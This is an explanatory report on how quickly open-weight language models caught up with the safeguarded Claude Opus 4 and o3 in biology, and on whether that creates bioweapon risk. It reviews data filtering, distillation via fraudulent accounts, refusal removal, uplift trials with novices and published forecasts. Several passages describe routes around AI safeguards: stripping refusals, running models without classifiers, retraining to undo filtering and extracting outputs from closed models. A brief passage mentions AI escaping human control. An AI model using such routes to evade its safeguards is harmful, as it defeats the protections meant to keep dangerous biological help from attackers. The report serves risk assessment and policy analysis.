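Maiwald and colleagues, who included researchers from UK AISI and SecureBio, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. This hurt larger models more than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but restoring the lost ability cost no more than about $80 of computing even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly found that later training may recover what filtering removed. In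 *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a newer method that suppresses medical knowledge while a model learns everything else. Reaching the level of an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after ordinary filtering, though the model had only a billion parameters.

Filtering delays the date only if it works and every developer able to publish a matching model uses it. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss seems to have made little difference. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering without giving details. They cite Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but none of the Chinese companies that now lead the open-weight field. Their sources include the system card for Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic's filtering removed useful biology from that model, it lowered the level that open-weight models have to reach and brought the date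 forward.

### Keeping the best weights closed

If a company reaches the 2025 level but doesn't release its weights, open-weight models take longer to match that level. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay that open release was the way forward for AI. By 7 April 2026, when Epoch AI published *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next generation closed. Meta released Muse Spark the next day without public weights, although it had said it planned to offer open versions eventually.

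Alibaba has kept some of its strongest recent models closed, a change that NTI links to a focus on profit. Baidu, another Chinese company, became more open after DeepSeek's success with R1 and published the weights of ERNIE 4.5.

One company's decision to withhold a model's weights matters less when several others are close behind. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen3.7-Max delayed open access to that level of capability by only about two months, until Kimi K3 came out. A long delay would require most of the leading open-weight developers to close their models at about the same time, perhaps under government pressure or because they need the revenue. If open-weight models have already matched the safeguarded systems, closing later models would not reverse that.

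### Training on closed models' outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A rival can also distill a closed model by sending it large numbers of questions and training on its answers, which takes far less computing than finding good answers by trial and error.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of such companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it makes this claim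 in support of restrictions on chip exports to China. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recalls that OpenAI had earlier accused DeepSeek of taking the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models to build R1.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can make up for a several-fold disadvantage in computing but not a tenfold one, and that it saves more for a developer that wants only a narrow capability. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

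Two people who work on open models think distillation explains less than it used to. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert describes it mainly as a way to start a model off before long rounds of reinforcement learning, which account for a growing share of its final ability. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, also attributes the large gains to reinforcement learning, and adds that Chinese companies could pay human experts for similar data but find models much cheaper. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect.

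The measured general lags already include whatever benefit distillation brings, so it shortens the lag in biology relative to the general lag only if it works better there than elsewhere. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a new field, so a developer that turned to biology late could gain a lot. But Anthropic's list of what the three companies sought is mostly reasoning, coding and tool use, and does not include biology.

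Safeguards on closed models may also keep biology out of the distilled data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's hacking results are weak because Anthropic's classifiers block the answers a rival would need to train on. The same reasoning applies to Opus 4, which refused more than half of SecureBio's questions on common laboratory techniques. If so, distillation helps open-weight models catch up faster in general than in biology.

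There is no direct evidence that blocked outputs hold back open-weight models in biology, and the evidence from hacking has become weaker. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which would be surprising if blocked outputs were a serious obstacle. The safeguards also did not cover every capable model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused none of the tasks in ABC-Bench.

### Specialised versions and added tools

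An open-weight model can get better at biology after its release, because universities, companies or people who intend harm can train it further on research papers. A specialised version could therefore match the 2025 systems even if the original model fell short, which would put the date of the match earlier than scores for the original models suggest.

Specialised training in biology could help an open-weight model match these systems months earlier, if the model was already close. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss, which about equalled o3 on SecureBio's tests but was only slightly ahead of an existing open-weight model. Outsiders might never learn when a match happened, since nobody has to publish a specialised version.

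Search tools can make up for some of the rare knowledge a smaller model lacks. Searching the literature helped ChatGPT Agent on some biology questions, so a fair comparison should let the open-weight model search as well. Anyone running an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine or biological software. NTI reports that coding agents, which write and correct programs with little supervision, have made such software easier to use than the specialised scientific agents of mid-2025 did. Open-weight models can use tools that did not exist when Anthropic and OpenAI tested their systems, which also favours an earlier match.

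Written know-how can also pass from one model to another without retraining. Zhong and colleagues had models write advice files based on their experience of earlier tasks. On new tasks, the open-weight model GLM-4.7-flash scored 0.363 with its own advice and 0.452 with advice from either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.6's score rose from 0.482 to 0.548 with Claude's advice but did not improve with GPT's. The improvements are modest and come from single runs, but they suggest that better instructions can recover part of what the open-weight models lost without a protocol.

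### The hardware needed to use a match

A published model may match Opus 4 on the day of its release, yet most people who download it may be unable to run it. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 1,600 gigabytes of memory, while Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, holds 141. Running the model takes at least 12 of these chips, plus memory for the conversation. At the $5 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, renting 12 would cost about $60 an hour. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality.

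Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computation but not much memory, since the next token may need different ones. Li found that a model's total parameter count predicts its factual knowledge better than the number used per token. Someone who kept only part of such a model to save memory would probably lose some of its rare knowledge.

Most users don't need their own hardware, because other companies run open-weight models for them. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. But a person who wants to avoid a host's filters has to own or rent suitable machines and know how to set them up. This limits who can privately use an open-weight model that matches the safeguarded systems, but it doesn't change when the match happens.

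Smaller models need less equipment but store fewer facts. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 71.5% for R1 to 62.1% for a version with 32 billion parameters and 49.1% for one with 7 billion. Better training will probably continue to improve the reasoning of models that fit on a home computer. If Li is right about stored facts, these models' recall of obscure biological facts will improve much more slowly, unless they can look them up.

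## Does matching the 2025 models mean being dangerous?

An open-weight model that equals Claude Opus 4 is dangerous only if Opus 4 would have been dangerous without its safeguards, and Anthropic never said that it would. The argument that a match creates a danger runs as follows:

1. Without safeguards, the reference models could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. An open-weight model matches them.
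3. People can remove or avoid that model's safeguards.
4. Novices therefore gain the help that Anthropic and OpenAI tried to withhold.

The claim about safeguards is the least likely of these to be wrong. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers, and people already share versions of many open-weight models with the refusals removed. Even if a developer filters the training data, further training may undo that protection, as UK AISI found for open-weight protein models.

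The evidence that an open-weight model matches the reference models is strong for general capability and partial for biology. The comparisons so far cover test questions and short tasks. Nobody has published a comparison of how well Opus 4 and an open-weight model guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the reference models could substantially help a novice. Some researchers believe models released in 2024 already could. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI treated the danger as close enough to justify precautions. Others point out that nobody has shown any of these models reached the dangerous level.

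### Evidence that the danger came earlier

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) examined three models from 2024: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They judged that the models gave them accurate guidance, in conversation, on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. If they are right, a dangerous model has been freely available since Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, ten months before Anthropic put its new safeguards on Opus 4, and it matters much less when open-weight models match Opus 4.

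Brent and McKelvey's conclusion depends on tacit knowledge being a smaller obstacle than many biologists believe. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and they argue that a language model can put the main elements of success in such projects into words.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio make a related case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, not expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole protocol in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure, which requires expert judgement, takes years of experience.

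The RAND study shows what the models could write, but it doesn't measure whether a novice could follow the guidance or find equally good guidance with a search engine. Earlier studies that compared models with the internet found little difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two of them. In an OpenAI test, GPT-4 gave 100 participants at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage. In an earlier RAND exercise, teams with a model produced attack plans no more viable than those of teams without one. Both studies used older models than Brent and McKelvey did, and neither included laboratory work.

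### The case for precaution

The companies' position requires much less evidence. If Anthropic was wrong to add safeguards to Opus 4, some legitimate biologists had harmless questions blocked, whereas wrongly leaving them off might have contributed to a catastrophe. A developer can reasonably act on a fairly small probability of danger when one mistake is so much worse than the other.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides some of the best outside evidence that the concern was reasonable. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. AISI also found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In its internal studies, novices succeeded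 at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but this shows uplift only if fewer novices would have succeeded without the model.

Three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, Epoch AI published a critique of the biological tests used by eight AI developers. One complaint was that models soon get near-perfect scores on public question sets, and nobody knows what a high score means for performance on the real task. The tests can also be artificial. For example, the designers of ProtocolQA inserted mistakes into published procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

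For the tests that are not simple question sets, developers disclosed so little that outsiders mostly had to take the results on trust. Anthropic did not publish the rubric for its planning trial, so readers could not tell what a plan scoring 63% was missing. Epoch AI also noted that companies have an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result creates extra work and delay. Since each company used its own tests, nobody could say how OpenAI's o4-mini, which was about as capable as Opus 4 overall, would have done in Anthropic's trial.

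Epoch AI then considered two objections that the tests did not fully address. Sceptics argue that a weapon-maker needs practical skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Epoch AI thought the sceptics were partly right on both points but might be overstating them. Virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as a much greater obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

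Epoch AI concluded that the tests made it plausible that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but did not provide strong evidence of it. It therefore considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

Epoch AI's verdict on Opus 4 concerns safeguards that Anthropic could later relax. The equivalent precaution for an open-weight model is to filter its training data or keep the weights private, and either burdens the developer more than adding a classifier. Someone could agree with the verdict and still want stronger evidence before asking a developer not to publish an equally capable model.

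### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence that the danger remains unproven comes from a trial in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn techniques used to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone.

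The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants therefore had roughly the help a novice would get from an open-weight model equal to Opus 4, so the trial comes close to directly testing the argument's conclusion. The listed models did not include ChatGPT Agent.

Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no protocol, so they had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to groups. The assessors did not know which group had produced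 each sample.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a relatively safe virus that cannot replicate by itself. Four participants with AI models completed all three, compared with five without. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also gives the results for each task in its account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

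| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Among all participants, none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came close, and it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 smaller steps across the last four tasks in the table, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

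So few people finished the core tasks that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Hong and colleagues therefore ran an analysis they had not planned, combining all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes a modest disadvantage, no effect and more than a doubling. They estimated an 85.5% probability of some benefit.

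The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a factor of 2.25. They clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, but it's less clear that they overestimated the relative benefit of AI. For the three core tasks, the later analysis estimated a factor of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, which just includes the forecast.

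Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk. He also warned that such trials might understate what models can do, because people are still learning how to use them. For example, 40% of the participants who had AI models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

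In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could spend much longer than eight weeks on the work.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A better model could help novices who failed because the models gave them bad advice, but it might not help much if they failed mainly because they lacked manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find out why the novices failed. Their analysis, carried out with RAND and published by SecureBio in November 2026, concentrates on the DNA-assembly task.

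That task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them before they started the laboratory work. Sixty people with models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on stage.

According to the notebooks, many of these people requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used the right method. If only these 29 had a realistic chance, the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41%. Some of the others might have failed at that stage even with the right pieces and method, so the true rate could be lower.

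Wrong advice from the models contributed to these failures. Joe Torres, another of the trial's researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models were much worse at handling poorly written questions.

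An open-weight model that only just matches Opus 4 might therefore give novices as little reliable help as Opus 4 did, but a more capable one might help them more. Kimi K3 scored close to Claude Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's tests of drug development and data analysis, so the 2025 trial may already underestimate how much the best open-weight models can help novices.

### Much larger uplift at a computer

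Novices gained far more from AI when the whole task took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. They usually completed one longer task each, either with models or without.

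| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Designing DNA fragments (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Across all the tests, access to models raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them.

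The exception was Long-Form Virology, where people without AI did about as well as those with it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper on which the task was based. This suggests that on the other tests the models helped mainly by finding or supplying knowledge that novices couldn't easily get from a search. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for Long-Form Virology, so its scores are less reliable.

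Models often did better alone than novices did when using them. The best model scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, while novices using models scored 25.3%. A model's own score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with it, even when no laboratory work is involved.

### Why both trials can be right

In a written test, the model can supply the whole answer and the novice only has to recognise and submit it, but in a laboratory the novice still has to do all the practical work after getting a correct answer.

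Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of choosing a workable plan from 30% to 60%, and one in five people with a workable plan can carry it out. In a written test with 76 people in each group, about 23 people without the model and 46 with it would find a workable plan. In a laboratory trial with groups of the same size, about five people without the model and nine with it would finish the work. The model doubles the success rate in both cases, but the difference of four people in the laboratory trial could easily be due to chance.

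The true effect of AI may also be smaller in the laboratory than on written questions. Participants had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and feedback on their samples, so those without AI had time to discover their mistakes and find better advice online. That is harder to do when answering a difficult written question.

Different test conditions may explain why the models gave poor advice on assembling DNA despite the 77.8% score for designing DNA fragments at a computer. The computer tasks came with detailed instructions, and the people attempting them could program. In the laboratory, novices had to work out for themselves what information the model needed. Models that struggle with poorly written questions would do worse there.

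Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies. They recommend separately measuring a person's ability to find information, plan, troubleshoot, do the physical work and recover from failure. On the evidence so far, the 2025 models substantially helped novices with information and planning, but it is still uncertain whether they substantially increased the number of novices who could complete the laboratory work.

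### What should an open-weight model be compared with?

Publishing an open-weight model that provides useful help may not add much danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Researchers call this added danger the release's marginal risk, and their estimates of it depend heavily on what they assume people would use instead.

Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task with web search, 4% with the best existing open-weight model and 5% with a new one. A more capable closed model might refuse so often that the novice's chance with it is only 3%. In this invented example, the new model adds three percentage points compared with web search, two compared with the closed model and one compared with the best existing open-weight model.

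| Alternative to the new model | Chance with the alternative | Increase from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2% | 3 points |
| Best existing open-weight model | 4% | 1 point |
| Closed model with imperfect safeguards | 3% | 2 points |

It makes sense to judge a single release by comparing the new model with the best help already available, as OpenAI and Meta partly did. In this example, that help is the existing open-weight model, so the release adds one point.

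Web search is the better comparison for judging whether open-weight models as a whole have become dangerous, because small increases can add up over many releases. Both human trials made this comparison, and the companies' fixed baselines have a similar purpose.

The comparison with closed models matters for a government considering limits on all powerful open-weight models, because such limits would achieve less if people could easily get dangerous help from closed models anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication that safeguards had caused them difficulty. But only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so the figure is weak evidence about the stronger safeguards that Anthropic had introduced. Participants were also answering test questions, while an attacker might have to get past a closed model's safeguards repeatedly for weeks without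 losing their account.

Open-weight and closed models also differ in whether a developer can reverse a decision. Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, while developers keep releasing models between them. For a closed model, he thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be acceptable, since the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem. METR points out that this reasoning fails for a release that nobody can take back.

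### Expected deaths and the benefits of open weights

In 2025, soon after Anthropic released Opus 4, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh the harm from dangerous open-weight models against their benefits. He estimated that releasing open-weight models that really could help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if equally capable models stayed closed behind good safeguards.

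Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and guesses that such models would raise the annual chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone would take an increase of about 0.33 points. Greenblatt also allows for deadlier pandemics and for one attack inspiring others, and he calls the estimate very uncertain.

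Greenblatt nevertheless thought that the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed this downside. His main concern was that much more powerful AI systems might escape human control, which he considered about 30% likely. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies retrain models and study their inner workings, and may also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought both effects could reduce the risk of losing control.

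His conclusion depends largely on the size of that other risk. He expected AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Lowering that figure by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of expected deaths from biological attacks. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely, or that open weights speed up dangerous AI development, could reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of pandemic deaths.

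Greenblatt did not recommend campaigning for such releases, since the deaths would be much more certain than the benefits. But he thought that people whose main worry is losing control of AI should not campaign against the releases either. He would change his mind about the benefits if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. He expected open weights to become harmful overall once models could greatly speed up AI research or the development of new biological weapons. In the meantime, he wanted developers to filter virology out of training data and to support better screening of DNA orders.

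One critic replied that safety researchers hardly used DeepSeek's largest open-weight models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing only small models, which would become dangerous later than large ones and be cheaper to filter. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models as their tools improved.

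Another critic doubted that there were many potential attackers, because terrorists already have cheap ways to cause great damage and seldom use them, which suggests that few want to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt accepted that this greatly reduced the risk, but replied that even a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to support his low probabilities. A different reader thought 0.1% was too low.

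The estimate of 100,000 deaths also applies only to models that have reached the dangerous level. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 had reached it, if people used it skilfully. He wrote this before the laboratory trial, in which novices with access to both o3 and Opus 4 completed the core tasks no more often than those without AI. That result is a reason to lower the 35% for similar beginners, but it is weaker evidence about people with laboratory training or about the stronger open-weight models released since.

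## How have published projections fared?

Many people have predicted that open-weight models would soon give dangerous help with biology. Few named a date, and most forecasts that do name one are about AI in general.

A forecast of this kind can also come true on one measure and not on another, so general capability, biology test results and official announcements need to be scored separately. Open-weight models had matched Claude Opus 4 and o3 in general capability by January 2026, but results on shared biology tests are mixed, and no developer or public body appears to have announced that an open-weight model has reached the ASL-3 or High level.

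### Adler's warning

One of the first forecasts appeared on the website Lawfare on 29 May 2025, a week after Anthropic released Opus 4. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Steven Adler (2025), who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, warned that AI able to help build biological weapons was coming and "could be widely available soon".

Adler's precedent was o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek roughly matched it with a model anyone could download. The same interval after Opus 4 would have ended in late September 2025, but Adler didn't give that date. "We don't know exactly when such a model will come about," he wrote. Companies wait different lengths of time before announcing models. OpenAI was rumoured to have had something like o1 for months before the preview, so DeepSeek may have needed more than four months to catch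 up. But another company might already have had an unannounced model as capable as Opus 4.

He also thought that AI developers had few secrets left and that more data and chips would keep producing better models. He therefore expected a few other companies to reach Anthropic's position, and then many more. OpenAI did so seven weeks later, when it classified ChatGPT Agent as High.

Open-weight models caught up on general capability faster than the four-month precedent suggested. The first one to outscore Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index came out eight weeks after Adler's article. But Adler was worried about practical help, and the precedent is less convincing there. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, and that open-weight models became useful for such work only in the summer of 2026. If they are right, R1 matched o1 on tests well before open-weight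 models were of much practical use.

The word "soon" also makes the forecast almost impossible to disprove, because someone who still expects an official finding about an open-weight model eighteen months later can say it will come soon. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, was similarly vague. He thought it likely that other companies "have or will soon have" models that could significantly help amateurs, and he gave no date for open-weight ones.

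### Dated forecasts for AI in general

In Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Alvin Ånestrand judged that AI could already help experts acquire and use known biological weapons. His median date for AI that could help novices do the same was late 2025. He expected AI to help experts develop new weapons by late 2026, and novices by early 2028.

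Ånestrand based the novice date on o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4 and an April 2025 statement from OpenAI that its models would cross the threshold "in the near future". He based the late 2026 date on METR's measure of task length. He assumed that AI could help experts with new research once it could complete eight-hour tasks fairly reliably, and he extended the trend to estimate that this would happen in December 2026. He called such measures "at best very weak proxies" for biological capability.

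None of these dates is for open-weight models. Ånestrand wrote that open-weight models had "likely passed" the level at which AI helps experts, and he planned to examine them in a later post. Adding a lag of four to eight months to his novice date would give roughly the spring or summer of 2026, but he did not make that forecast.

Even for closed models, the novice forecast is hard to grade. Ånestrand equated his threshold with OpenAI's High level, which OpenAI had applied to ChatGPT Agent before he wrote. But OpenAI applied it as a precaution, and in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training. If a precautionary classification counts, models reached the threshold before the date Ånestrand forecast, but if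 only a positive finding counts, they may have reached it well after that date.

Forecasting platforms had the same difficulty. In January 2025, six forecasters on Metaculus gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would report a CBRN risk score of High or above by the end of the year (*OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*). Ånestrand later quoted 65% for a question with the same wording, and 37% for whether Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system in 2025. By the time Ånestrand quoted these figures, Anthropic had activated ASL-3 protections and OpenAI had classified an agent as High.

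Ånestrand may have copied figures that nobody had updated, but the wording of the questions could also have left someone who knew exactly what both companies had done unsure how to answer. Anthropic had switched on the safeguards without deciding that Opus 4 needed them. The OpenAI question referred to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, while OpenAI's category covers only biology and chemistry.

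Another question, *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk*, had odds of 57% for the start of 2026, 75% for the start of 2027 and 87% for 2030. Despite its title, it also counts AI that makes non-experts much better at sophisticated hacking, so the answer could be yes without any progress in biology. The AI also doesn't need to have open weights.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with excellent forecasting records, asked about consequences rather than dates. Forecasting AI Futures describes one scenario from the survey in which AI helped 10% of non-experts make influenza virus, along with progress on two other tasks. The median biologist thought this would raise the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe from 0.3% to 2.3%, and the median superforecaster thought it would raise the risk from 0.38% to 3%. A trial could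 show whether AI had reached the level in the scenario, but the survey figures don't indicate when it will.

### Forecasts about open-weight models

Policy papers have mostly avoided naming a year. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, which drew on 21 experts, predicted that within two to five years language models would run biological workflows at least as well as human experts, but it gave no date for an open-weight model to reach a danger threshold. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, warned that popular language models "could soon drastically lower the informational barriers" to biological attacks, but it also gave no year.

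Teran gives a precedent from biology. Boltz-1, an open competitor to Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, came out six months after it with comparable capabilities and used a quarter of the training computation. Both are specialised tools for predicting the shapes of molecules, so the gap between them is a weak guide to how soon an open-weight chatbot can coach a novice. Still, six months is close to the lags researchers have measured for language models.

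The projection that comes closest to naming a year was made in an argument about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. A 2025 post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t …*, objected that the scenario ignored open-weight models even though they were only about a year behind. Kokotajlo replied that a minor developer might publish "an open-weights equivalent of the Feb 2027 model" in 2028. He added that he wasn't confident and that such a model might not be released.

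The model of February 2027 exists only in the scenario, so no real model can be tested against it. The implied lag of 11 to 22 months would put a match for Opus 4 between April 2026 and March 2027, much later than the general match came. But Kokotajlo was describing a period when AI speeds up research inside the closed companies, which could leave open-weight developers further behind than they were in 2025.

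Another reply, apparently also Kokotajlo's, explained that the scenario has no engineered pandemic between 2025 and 2027 because open-weight models would not be good enough to do all the work alone and few groups would want to try. Nobody can check this forecast until the end of 2027. Even if no attack happens by then, the reason could be either that the models were too weak or that nobody used them for one.

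The post that started the argument relied on Epoch AI's older estimate of a one-year lag. By February 2026 its author was assuming a shorter one. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* supposes that open-weight models will go on trailing by "only 6-12 months". That range has held up fairly well for general capability:

- On Epoch AI's index, the waits that ended with Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 lasted between 5.7 and 8.4 months.
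- CAISI, the American government institute, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May, according to Signal and Syntax.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin (2026) of the AI company Doubleword projected that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones around 3 December 2026. Dborin found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024 and extended that trend in a straight line. Past that date, the same line would put open-weight models ahead of every closed one, which is a good reason to distrust it.

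Dborin distrusted it too, so he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the others had grown moderately. A forecast for biology based on the headline index would therefore have relied on a trend that came largely from coding. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, similarly objects that a single number doesn't show which capabilities open-weight models have matched.

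### Forecasts that closed models would pull away

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the opposite prediction in his essay *Situational Awareness*. The 2025 post about *AI 2027* quotes his argument that almost all progress in training methods happened inside the leading companies, which had stopped publishing it, so outsiders would have to rediscover each advance. He expected "far more divergence" within a couple of years, including between closed and open-weight models.

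Open-weight models caught up faster instead. When Aschenbrenner wrote, GPT-4 had gone about 15 months without an open-weight match on Epoch AI's index. Later models that have been matched were all matched within 9.4 months. In early 2026 the average lag was four to six months, depending on how strictly one defines a match. Epoch AI compares the average score gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

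Open-weight models' lag on private benchmarks has grown since January 2025, which gives Aschenbrenner's projection some support. But the lag was unusually small that month, and its growth since then does not amount to the lasting separation he described.

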